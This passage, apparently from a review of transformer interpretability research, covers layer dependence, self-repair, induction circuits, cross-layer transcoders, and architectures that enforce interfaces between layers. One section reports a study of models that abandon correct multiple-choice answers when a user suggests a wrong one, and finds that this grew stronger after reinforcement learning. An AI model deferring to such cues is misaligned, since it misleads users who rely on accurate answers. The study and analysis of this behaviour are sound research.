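The measure for each pair of layers is the largest change at any token across ten problems, to detect layers that matter only occasionally. Unlike δ, it includes effects that reach the later layer through the layers in between.

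Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed the updates of many later layers. The effect on later updates was much smaller for layers in the second half, but skipping one of them still affected the model's predictions about as much. The second half therefore looks more like an ensemble whose layers make important but largely independent contributions. Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect there, except for a few at the very top, so the second half doesn't seem to produce results that later tokens use.

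The weak dependence in the second half is partly due to the small size of the updates. At about the same depth, the updates became much shorter relative to the stream. Each layer receives a normalized state, so removing a relatively small update hardly changes its input. Late layers could therefore show little dependence on each other by this measure even if they all used the same format and responded to the same content.

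In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's update from the input of a single later layer and left everything else unchanged. This showed which earlier updates each layer uses directly. Only a few pairs of layers had strong links, and the layers in those pairs were not necessarily close together. Measurements on neighbouring layers alone would miss the more distant pairs.

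If a model solved a calculation step by step, the numbers needed for later steps should matter until later layers. Researchers tested this by replacing the state at one token with an average state, one layer at a time. In a simple arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the stack, whichever step they belonged to. Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps, so the architecture does not rule out step-by-step calculation.

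Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. The maps were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. But the study tested only this pair of models, and accurate linear prediction does not show that two layers perform the same computation.

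Unlike in Llama, the early layers of Qwen 3 32B hardly used each other's results from previous tokens. Those results began to have an effect only around layer 40, and a single layer combined most of them. That layer is a better candidate for a boundary between stages than anything the same experiments found in Llama, but the other Qwen 3 models had no such layer.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used a similar measure on Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models. They report that removing middle layers changed later updates the most, even when they skipped a layer only while the model read the question and restored it for the answer. The middle layers must therefore have left something in the question's states that the answer depended on.

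Both studies found that late layers have little influence on other layers, but they disagree about the earliest layers, which had a strong influence in Llama 3.1 70B. They may disagree because they combine results across tokens differently. In their layer ablations, Zhang and colleagues averaged each layer's update over all positions before comparing it, so opposite changes at different tokens could cancel out. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum instead. Zhang and colleagues describe their layer results mostly in words and heat maps, and the sensitive region was less sharply defined in Gemma than in the Qwen models.

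In a separate experiment on what the middle layers add, models read word sequences that followed patterns such as ABBA. The sequences, which included "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", used two vocabularies with no words in common. A classifier was trained to recognize the pattern from a layer's updates on one vocabulary and then tested on the other. It worked best in the middle layers, where the updates also revealed less about the last visible word. These layers evidently write some information in a form that doesn't depend on the particular words, but the experiment didn't test whether later layers use it.

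Zhang and colleagues also ranked attention heads by how strongly pairs of heads jointly predicted each other's later activity. Accuracy on maths problems fell fastest when they removed the highest-ranked heads first and slowest when they removed the lowest-ranked first. The ranking uses only the lengths of the heads' outputs, so it cannot show what information the heads exchange.

### Layers that appear to compensate

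In language models, some later components do respond to a deletion as the refinement account predicts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time from a language model and found that another compensated. Each removal affected only a few later layers. The compensation occurred even without dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

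Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same self-repair for single attention heads in several model families, on text similar to the training data. On average, later components restored only part of the missing effect, and the amount varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes they overcorrected, making the effect larger than before.

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that contribute to this self-repair. One is the final normalization. If removing a head makes the final state 10% shorter, normalization makes everything that remains 11% larger, and the correct answer's score may recover even though no later component has changed its output. The other is a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase part of the head's output but erase less when the head is missing.

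*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent compensation is often opposition that already exists in the unaltered model. Suppose one head adds 4 to a token's score and a later head subtracts a quarter of that, for a total of 3. If a researcher removes the first head, the later one subtracts nothing and the total is 0. The score has fallen by only 3, although the removed head had added 4, so the later head seems to have restored 1. The dependence δ is −1 whether this is described as compensation or as existing opposition. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check whether the later head opposes the earlier one in normal runs.

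The paper did this for a task in which a model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. All seven heads that responded in proportion to the intervention were counterweights of this kind. The erasure that Janiak and colleagues observed would have the same effect. If they had deleted the layer-0 head in their small model, the six layer-2 heads that normally cancel most of that head's output would have looked like backups.

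*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports correction between layers in ordinary runs, several times on nearly every token. Csordás and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 70B are compatible with this. Updates pointed partly against the existing state through much of the first half of the layers, and partly along it in the second half. However, they compared each update with the whole state, so their results do not show that a layer is correcting the one immediately before it.

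Self-repair also seems to depend on depth. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped layers in transformers that predict values in tables. Performance recovered over the following layers when the skipped layer was in the middle or late in the stack, but in most of the models it did not recover when an early layer was skipped. This matches Jastrzębski and colleagues' proposal that early layers build representations and later ones refine them.

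What self-repair implies about encapsulation depends on how it happens. If a later layer recomputes a missing result, the information behind that result must still be in the residual stream, so the earlier layer does not hide its inputs from later ones. If a later layer instead normally offsets part of the result, and stops when the result is missing, it needs only the result itself and would work even if the inputs were gone. With either mechanism, deleting a layer can do little damage to the predictions even though later layers respond strongly to its output.

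## Channels between components inside the stream

Csordás and colleagues found strong direct links between only a few pairs of layers, and those layers were not always close together. Each layer contains many heads and neurons, so a link may involve only one component in each layer. Some pairs of components could therefore have an interface even if the layers that contain them do not.

### Connections across any number of layers

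Suppose a neuron in layer 3 writes along the direction w, and a neuron in layer 20 has input weights r. If the first neuron's activation rises by a, the state changes by aw, and the skip path carries this change to layer 20. There it changes the second neuron's input by

a (r · w)

The number r · w acts like a direct weight between the two neurons, although 16 layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual weight. For whole components, the virtual weights are the matrix product W_in W_out, where W_out is the earlier component's output matrix and W_in is the later component's input matrix.

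For example, suppose the stream holds three numbers and the first neuron writes along (1, 2, 0). Reader A has input weights (1, 1, 0), and reader B has (2, −1, 0). An activation of 0.5 adds (0.5, 1, 0) to the stream. A's input rises by 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, while B's changes by 1 − 1 = 0. B uses both of the numbers that changed, but its weights make the two changes cancel.

The strength of a connection between two components does not depend on the stream's arbitrary coordinates, because rotating the coordinates rotates the read direction r and the write direction w together. But the strength measures only the direct effect of one component on the other. Normalization rescales that effect by a factor that depends on the whole state, and the layers in between may respond to w or erase it.

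Each attention head in GPT-2 Small reads and writes only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions at a time, which leaves plenty of room for heads to use separate subspaces. But a randomly chosen 64-dimensional subspace would capture a twelfth of a typical vector's squared length, so two heads are completely isolated from each other only if training has arranged their weights that way.

An earlier head can affect a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. Changing the queries or keys alters which positions the later head attends to, and changing the values alters what information it moves. When two heads connect through values, they behave like a single head. For example, if both attend to the previous token, together they carry information from two tokens back.

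### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues found a connection through keys in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. It lets the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. For example, if a text contains "visiting Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, the model should predict "Sally".

A head in the first layer attends mainly to the previous token and writes information about it to the stream. In the second layer, an induction head forms its query from the current token, "Aunt", and compares that query with what the first head wrote at each earlier position. The table shows an idealized version.

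| Position | Own token | Previous token, from the first head | Match with the query "Aunt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "Aunt" | Aunt | visiting | 0 |
| "Sally" | Sally | Aunt | 1 |
| Second "Aunt" | Aunt | comma | 0 |

The induction head attends to "Sally", copies that token's identity and raises its score.

If x is the embedding of the current token and p that of the token before some earlier position, this part of the attention score is proportional to

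x · Mp, where M = W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V

W_V and W_O are the first head's value and output matrices, and W_Q and W_K are the induction head's query and key matrices. The circuit works if M gives high scores when x and p are the same token. One sign of this is that M has mostly positive eigenvalues, because if Mp = λp and λ is positive, then p matches itself. Elhage and colleagues found strongly positive eigenvalues for all the induction heads. The heads also continued repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

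This connection resembles a narrow shared format. It carries one variable, the identity of the previous token, in a code that the induction head's key matrix can use. That code has to differ from the code a position uses to store its own token, or the induction head could not tell the position after "Aunt" from the first "Aunt". The results on random sequences are good evidence that the format works for tokens in general. In principle, any other head that wrote the same information in the same code could replace the first head.

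However, the channel is not exclusive. A later correction to the study fixed a software bug and showed more connections between heads than the original analysis had found. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Narrow channels between heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such channels in the weights of larger models, mainly GPT-2 Small. They started from a score that Elhage and colleagues had used:

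‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖)

Here W₁ describes what the earlier head moves, W₂ describes what the later head reads, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. For whole heads, pairs that earlier experiments had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each reading from one direction and writing to one. A few parts stood out. In one head, a single part scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts.

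These heads help the model complete sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". One head detects that "John" occurs twice. It affects several inhibition heads, which steer a mover head's attention away from "John", so the mover head copies "Mary". The duplicate-detecting head's signal used two dimensions, and each inhibition head's signal to the mover head used mainly one.

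Deleting the best-connected part of an inhibition head generally reduced the mover head's preference for attending to "Mary" by 7% to 14%. The effect is modest, but several inhibition heads send the same kind of signal, and later components can compensate for a deletion. A more informative experiment replaced an inhibition head's output with multiples of the direction its best-connected part writes. Moving one way along this direction made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which names were used.

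The channel therefore has a simple content type, a single number that indicates which of two positions to avoid. This is the clearest case of a local content type among the circuits described here, because the researchers could write their own values into the channel and the later head responded as predicted. But the channel only partly determined the answer. When they patched it between sentences that differed in only one respect, the original name's logit advantage over the other name fell by 97.5% on average, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases.

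Merullo and colleagues also tested lists. The text named several objects, then repeated all but one in a different order, and the model had to supply the missing one. One dimension was no longer enough to select every object, but three dimensions, each from a different part, were enough for short lists. Each region of this three-dimensional space directed the mover head to a different place in the list. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented.

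Setting the three numbers according to the right answer's position raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unaltered model's accuracy with four. The researchers supplied the answer's position, so these results show that the mover head can use the signal and that the model often fails to compute it correctly.

They found no comparably narrow channel for the induction circuit. One likely reason is that its first head has to transmit the identity of any token in the vocabulary, which takes more room than transmitting a position in a short list. The method also relied on earlier work to identify the heads, and its scores for queries and keys do not apply cleanly to models that add position information inside attention.

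### Cross-layer transcoders

Heads are large components that take part in many unrelated tasks, and the MLPs lie between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda therefore explored transcoders, which approximate an MLP with a wider layer in which few units are active at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, which are latents like those of a sparse autoencoder, read the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP there and of every later MLP:

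zₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗhₗ)

reconstruction of MLP l's output = D₁,ₗ z₁ + D₂,ₗ z₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗ zₗ

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The matrix D₂,ₗ contains the directions that latents from layer 2 write at layer l. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes having many active latents.

The researchers then replaced the MLPs with the transcoder and kept the original attention. To study one prompt, they also froze the attention weights and normalization factors at their original values, and added error terms to correct for the transcoder's errors. Each latent's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, token embeddings and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The weight of an arrow is the earlier latent's activation times its effective connection to the later one, including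 any route through the frozen attention heads. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended work with these graphs.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one example, the model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

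In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. Separately, latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote the names of capitals. These and the Texas latents activate latents that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses the Texas latents. The researchers grouped the latents by hand.

They checked the graph by changing latents in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the latents for saying a capital made the model produce words that were not capitals.

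Next, the researchers replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". In this small substitution test, the later layers used California in the same way they had used Texas. The same kind of swap needed a stronger intervention when the replacement was not a US state. The format may therefore be less suitable for other places, though a stronger intervention may also push the model further from its normal activations.

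### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their transcoder had 30 million latents, with about 235 active per token, and its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues also trained a transcoder on a smaller, 18-layer model. With this transcoder in place of the MLPs and no error terms, the model's top prediction matched the original's for 50% of test tokens. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence. Adding error terms makes the outputs match exactly, but the error terms are themselves unexplained. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through latents, and the rest came from error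 terms.

Because attention is frozen, the graphs also miss connections through queries and keys, including the one-number channel from the inhibition heads to the mover head. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text about Aunt Sally that ended with a second "Aunt", the graph linked the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It could not show why the model attended to the earlier "Sally", which is the central step in an induction circuit.

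The transcoder may also produce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the model's. Suppose that layer 1 computes a = max(0, x) and writes it to the stream, and layer 2 reads a and adds 2a in another direction. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both updates with one latent that reads x at layer 1 and writes at both layers, which keeps fewer latents active than using one for each layer. But if an experimenter erased a between the two layers, the real layer 2 would add nothing, while the transcoder would still add 2a. The transcoder therefore omits layer 2's dependence on layer 1's output, which is where any interface would be.

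*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows a transcoder rewriting a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations, in a toy model whose true circuit was known. The penalty on active latents could encourage this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. In a suggestive example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt matched Zagreb with Croatia and asked for Copenhagen's counterpart. Separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer transcoder moved all of those latents to layer 1.

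Interventions on the original model partly address this worry. Across pairs of latents, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier latent. When the researchers perturbed both the original model and the error-corrected replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore better evidence for a connection between nearby latents than for a long chain of them.

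### Connections without a function

Two components can have a large virtual weight between them without exchanging anything. A model represents more features than the stream has dimensions (superposition), so their directions cannot all be at right angles, and many pairs of latents have non-zero connections simply because their directions overlap. If two latents are never active on the same text, the connection between them has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues call such connections interference. For a latent that promoted the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games.

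Their partial remedy multiplies each virtual weight V by a measure of how often the two latents are active together:

V × (average of z₁z₂) / (average of z₂)

Here z₁ is the activation of the earlier latent and z₂ that of the later one, and the averages run over many texts. A connection with a virtual weight of 5 gets a corrected weight of zero if its two latents are never active together. After this correction, more of the game latent's strongest connections made sense. But the correction also promoted some connections with tiny virtual weights, and it handles suppression badly, because a latent that successfully suppresses another will seldom be active at the same time as the one it suppresses.

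The units can depend on context. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and found no latent that was active for all of them. If different latents promote the same word in different contexts, a connection found on one prompt may not operate on the next. The model may still have a consistent code for the word that the transcoder splits into too many latents, so this result is stronger evidence against using latents as units than against a shared format.

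### Cues in multiple-choice questions

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for a mechanism shared across many prompts by studying models that abandon a correct answer because of a cue. A typical cue is a user saying "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. Others include a false earlier answer attributed to the model and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.

The study distinguishes two kinds of attention head. A reader head attends most often from the last token of the prompt to the letter of the option that the cue favours. A writer head usually attends to something else, but replacing its output with its output from a run without the cue reverses many of the answer changes that the cue caused. In three models, restoring eight heads in this way reversed 69% to 92% of the changes across four types of cue, compared with at most 8% for random heads. In two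 of these models, restoring heads that Gupta and colleagues chose without using one type of cue still reversed 60% to 98% of the changes which that type caused. Different cues therefore seem to affect the answer through largely the same components, as one would expect if those components shared a format. In a fourth model, Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

Whether a model uses these heads depends on the context. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B often followed cues in plain text, but much less often in chat format. In one comparison, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question made it switch to the cued answer on 46% of the questions, while the same texts without chat roles never made it switch. A connection can therefore exist in the weights but have little effect until something else in the prompt activates it.

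Gupta and colleagues then compared successive versions of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. One version came from training on preferences between pairs of answers, and the next from further training by reinforcement learning, which in both models strengthened the effect of cues. To find where the difference arose, the researchers ran each version with the other's attention weights in six layers just below the reader heads. They call these layers the middle band: layers 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo. Everything else stayed the same. The result of a swap is

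M = (s_swapped − s_own) / (s_other − s_own)

where s is the amount by which a cue raises the probability of the wrong answer it favours. If a cue adds 0.40 in one version, 0.50 in the other and 0.47 after the swap, M is 0.7. For suggested answers, M was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both models and in both directions.

In Tulu, the middle band failed the first control test. The researchers had required in advance that its effect be more than twice that of any random set of six layers outside the middle band and the reader layers. Some of these random sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer head, and gave M between 0.63 and 0.74. A second round of controls also excluded the writer layer, and M stayed below 0.3 in absolute value for all 20 new random sets in each model.

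The effects of the middle band and the writer layer must overlap, because they cannot each account for a separate 60% or more of the difference. This would make sense if both lay on the same route from the cue to the answer. But Gupta and colleagues noticed the role of layer 17 only after seeing the results, and in a first run with other types of cue, one random set in Tulu still reached 0.47. The swaps are good evidence that attention in the middle band matters, but weaker evidence that it matters more than attention in the writer layer.

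Swapping attention weights also doesn't reveal a content type, because it shows where the two versions differ but not how the information the heads move is encoded. Swapping only the queries in OLMo gave M of 0.54 to 0.57, which suggests that the difference lies largely in what the middle layers' queries match. In Tulu, queries, keys and values each accounted for part of the difference.

The evidence for a channel from readers to writers is weaker still. Changing how strongly the reader heads attended to the cue did not move Tulu's answers towards the other version's, and it moved OLMo's less than halfway. Gupta and colleagues tested the path from reader to writer heads directly only in Gemma-2-2b, where the writer heads also passed on the effect of three random heads from the same layers. A writer head that responds to many sources fits a shared code better than one used only between readers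 and writers, and in this respect it resembles the broadcast that Gurnee and colleagues describe in the workspace.

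## Designs that impose an interface

In a standard transformer, any later layer can use or overwrite what is in the residual stream, so the channels between components are unprotected. Some designs change the architecture or training to guarantee at least part of an interface. The table shows how far each design meets the four conditions for a typed interface.

| Design | Fixed format | Reliance on declared content | Encapsulation | Substitution |
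|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | No | No | Partly | No |
| Looped layers | Partly | No | No | No |
| Random layer order in training | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Named variables | Location and values, but not meaning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate streams for attention and MLPs | No | Partly | No | No |
| A prediction at every layer | For the prediction only | No | No | No |

### Encoders and decoders

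The original transformer, built for translation, had two stacks of layers, an encoder and a decoder. Most current language models have a single stack and are called decoder-only, according to *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In a translation model, the encoder turns the source sentence into one vector per token. The decoder has its own residual stream, which starts from the embeddings of the words it has already produced. The decoder can access the source sentence only through an extra attention sublayer in each of its layers, which takes its queries from the decoder's stream and its keys and values from the encoder's final states.

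In a single transformer stack, all the information that later layers receive from earlier ones crosses the boundary between them, but a skip path also crosses it, so the layers on both sides share coordinates. In an encoder-decoder model, no skip path runs from the encoder to the decoder, so the two can use different coordinates. An engineer could rotate the encoder's whole stream and undo the rotation in the matrices that compute the decoder's cross-attention keys and values, without changing the decoder's stream. The two streams could even have different widths.

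The boundary only partly hides the encoder's intermediate states. The encoder's final state is the embedding plus all the updates, so an intermediate result reaches the decoder unless a later encoder layer erases it. If the two-layer example were an encoder, the decoder would receive (5, 2), where the 2 is what layer 0 produced.

The architecture also doesn't specify what the encoder's final states mean. The two stacks train together, so the decoder adapts to whatever representation the encoder learns. A separately trained encoder would probably need an adapter, as did the vision models that Mai and colleagues joined. Any loss in performance from the boundary is hard to isolate, because encoder-decoder models usually differ from decoder-only models in other ways. For example, an encoder's attention normally covers later tokens as well as earlier ones.

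### Looped layers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times. One reason to do this is that a transformer of fixed depth performs a fixed number of steps in a row, which puts inherently sequential problems out of reach of a single pass. Mohamud and Ravanelli (2026), in *Random Recursive Models*, write the simplest loop as

h(t+1) = f(h(t), E(x))

where E(x) is the encoded input and f is the repeated layer or group of layers. They place the recurrent-depth language models of Geiping and colleagues (2025) in this family. Ng repeated layers in a finished model, whereas a looped model repeats them during training, so f has to learn to work on its own output.

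A variable that f needs on every pass must therefore stay where f can use it. The layer in the earlier example moves a plural marker s to the second coordinate by adding (−s, s) to (s, 0). On a second pass, the first coordinate is zero, so the same layer adds nothing. In a standard stack, the next layer could have different weights that use the second coordinate.

The code can still vary between passes. A layer that swaps two coordinates, by adding (b − a, a − b) to (a, b), would alternate between two codes. If the state also contained a count of the passes, f could use it to identify the current code. Looping requires each pass to produce something the next pass can process, but it does not fix what any part of the state means. It also does not provide encapsulation. Some looped models supply E(x) again at every step, which gives each pass direct access to the input.

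Mohamud and Ravanelli's own design has a stricter constraint. It keeps a pool of layers and picks one at random at each step, separately for every example, during both training and inference. Two layers and 16 steps allow 65,536 possible sequences. Each layer must therefore process the output of either layer, and the final classifier must accept both. The table compares this design, run for 16 steps, with ordinary transformers.

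| Task | Eight layers in fixed order | Two layers in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-10) | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Sudoku | 85.8% | 84.5% |
| Zebra logic puzzles | 95.0% | 95.5% |

The random models had about a quarter of the parameters but ran twice as many layers per example. Accuracy on Sudoku rose to 86.0% with four layers in the pool. Mohamud and Ravanelli estimated the uncertainty by evaluating a single trained model three times, so differences this small might disappear if the models were retrained.

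A model trained with 16 steps solved 82.9% of a set of hard mazes, and 87.1% when it ran for 24 steps without more training. Its states evidently stayed in a usable format beyond the depth it was trained for, although performance could fall with far more steps. The order of the layers still made some difference. On CIFAR-10, combining the predictions from 16 random layer sequences raised accuracy from 91.7% to 92.3%, which could not happen if every sequence gave the same prediction.

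These are small, specialized tasks. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) also tests a related model on ordinary text. This model chooses the order of its layers for each input, and after pretraining it performed competitively with three baselines. On Sudoku and mazes, it used different orders for different solution strategies, and the researchers could force a strategy by changing the order. The layers thus behaved somewhat like routines that a program can call in different orders, though this does not show what information they passed to each other.

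### Shuffling layers in training

In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) took pretrained 12-layer vision transformers and trained them further, putting the layers in a new random order for every batch of images. Each layer still ran exactly once. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would score 0.1%.

| Model | Further training | Original order | Random order |
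|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Fixed order | 82.6% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Shuffled | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| DeiT-B | Fixed order | 81.2% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | Shuffled | 76.6% | 66.6% |

Without shuffled training, both models did no better than guessing when their layers ran in a random order. Llama 2's performance fell much less when Sun and colleagues shuffled its layers, but they shuffled only the middle ones and left the first and last in place. In the first two models, shuffled training lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points when the layers ran in their original order, and running them in a random order lowered it by another 10 to 12. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, a smaller set of images, where ViT-B/16 fell from 89.6% to 64.4% even in the original order.

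The shuffled layers did not become interchangeable. Freiberger and colleagues measured how much each layer changed the vector that the model uses for classification, and found that layers often made larger updates near their original positions than elsewhere. A shuffled model therefore seems to tolerate a misplaced layer partly because that layer makes only a small update, so the skip path carries the state past it almost unchanged.

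Running layers in random order stops a layer from relying on a particular predecessor, but the state can still show how many layers have run. For example, if every layer added 1 to the same coordinate, that coordinate would give each layer's position. To test whether position information could survive shuffling, the researchers attached a small linear classifier to every layer and trained the whole model to make each classifier predict its layer's current position, which the classifiers did with 99.99% accuracy.

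Training rewarded the model for this, so the result shows only that a shuffled model can encode its depth in the state. There is some evidence that shuffled models normally do so. In a model trained without the classifiers, the outputs of a single layer still varied with its position. Giving the layers their position directly raised ViT-B/16's accuracy in random order by only 0.8 points and slightly lowered DeiT-B's, which would be expected if the layers already had this information.

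### Named variables

A compiled transformer has labelled coordinates because a person wrote the program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers that keep this kind of format while learning the program from data. Every variable has its own coordinates. An attention head must choose one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values, and it adds its output to the state as a new variable:

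new state = [old state; output of the head]

If each variable has k possible values, a model with L layers and H heads per layer needs (2 + LH)k coordinates, where the 2 stands for the token and its position. For example, a model with two layers, one head per layer and ten possible values per variable needs 40 coordinates. In larger versions, MLPs are lookup tables that take two variables and produce a third.

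Gradient descent cannot directly train a model to make all-or-nothing choices between variables, so training starts with weighted mixtures of variables and gradually sharpens each mixture until only one variable remains. Researchers can then convert the model into a Python program that computes the same function.

One model learned to continue sequences such as "a1b2b2a", where the answer is the number that followed the earlier "a". It developed an induction circuit, which connects two attention heads. Elhage and colleagues had to infer this kind of connection from the eigenvalues of a matrix product, but in this model it is a named variable in the code.

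Each module depends only on the variables it selects, and another module that wrote the same values could replace it exactly. But the state is not encapsulated, because the model never removes a variable and any later module can select the original tokens.

A variable with a fixed name and location can still mean different things at different positions. In a program that sorts numbers, Friedman and colleagues found a head that attends to a 1 from early positions and to a 4 from most later ones. Its output always has the same location and the same possible values, but the meaning of those values depends on the position. The constraint makes the channel visible, but the model still learns how to use it during training.

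The restrictions also reduced accuracy. The programs reached more than 99% on five of seven algorithmic tasks, but only 75.7% on listing tokens by frequency. Standard transformers did better on most of the tasks, and in the hardest setting the gap exceeded 50 percentage points. On finding names of people, places and organizations in news text, however, a program had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer. None of these tasks requires a model to predict general text.

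### Correct variables and wrong answers

Accuracy per token hides much of the performance that these designs lose. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained new programs and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right. The best initial program for addition got 75.1% of tokens right but only 2.7% of complete answers. For ranking by frequency, the figures were 82.9% and 16.5%.

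Part of the loss came from sharpening the mixtures into discrete choices. In one training run on addition, a model that still used mixtures got 90.5% of complete answers right. The program extracted from the same weights got only 14.2%, though the two scores used slightly different rules about filler tokens. The model apparently depended on mixtures of variables, which the final format does not allow. Training it until the choices were discrete brought the score back up to 56.1%.

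Later parts of a program can also misuse a correct variable. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the numbers in order of frequency are 4, 3, 1, but one program answered 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the incorrect 4 in that answer to a variable that correctly held the number of 4s in the input.

| Contribution to the second answer | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the count | 15.89 | 15.80 |
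| The count of 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

The count lowered the right answer's score far more than the wrong answer's. A content type can therefore be correct at the boundary even when the next part has learned to respond to it wrongly.

Named variables make such errors easier to locate. Another program, which counts how often each number occurs, returned 6 for a sequence of seven 4s. Its counting variable held the correct value, 7, but its list of possible answers stopped at 6 because the training data contained no larger count. The researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, all of which were then correct on all 335,922 possible inputs. The frequency-ranking programs were harder to understand. Each had 96 learned components and more than 2,000 lines of code. Lee and colleagues explained particular errors but did not recover the whole algorithm.

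### Separate streams for attention and MLPs

Two designs from March 2026 separate the contents of the stream less strictly and apply the separation to language models. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the state into a token stream p, which starts as the embedding, and a context stream c, which starts at zero. Attention writes only to p, and the MLPs write only to c:

new p = p + Attention(queries and keys from p + c, values from p)

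new c = c + MLP(p + c)

Components write to separate streams, but queries, keys and MLPs all read the sum of the streams. Only the values are computed from the token stream alone. The MLPs' results can still affect the token stream through the attention weights, which depend on the sum.

Suppose the context stream holds a number s at the current position, and a head can attend to two earlier tokens whose values are 1 and 0. The head uses s to give the first token a score of s and the second a score of 0. Its output is then

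1 × 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) + 0 × 1/(1 + eˢ) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

If s is 2, the head writes 0.88 to the token stream, and if s is −1, it writes 0.27. A later layer could recover s from this number, even though no value came from the context stream. The architecture therefore permits such a leak, but this example doesn't show that the trained models use it.

Kerce and Fox also tested a version that never updates the token stream, so attention writes to the context stream instead. This closes the leak, since the token stream always equals the embedding. But it also guarantees every layer access to the original tokens, which is the opposite of encapsulation.

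### The cost of separate streams

In six-layer models trained on grade-school teaching materials, the loss rose from 2.58 with a single stream to 2.67 with two, and to 2.66 with a frozen token stream. Kerce and Fox describe this as an increase of about 3%. Loss is normally the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a rise of 0.09 means about 9% higher perplexity.

One design restricts how attention heads and MLPs can mix different parts of the residual stream. It divides the stream into six slices, one for each head. In the strictest setting, each head's values and output stay in its own slice, and the MLPs process each slice separately. A milder setting lets heads exchange slices, with a single weight for each pair of heads.

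| Attention values and outputs | MLPs | Loss | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free mixing | Free mixing | 2.42 | |
| One weight per pair of heads | Free mixing | 2.48 | 6% |
| Separate slices | Free mixing | 2.50 | 8% |
| Separate slices | Separate slices | 2.62 | 22% |

Queries and keys mix all the slices in every setting, so information can still cross between heads through the attention weights. The performance penalties in the table are relative to the model with free mixing, which already had two streams, so they exclude the penalty for having two streams. The comparison between one and two streams used models with restricted attention, so neither experiment gives the full penalty relative to an ordinary transformer.

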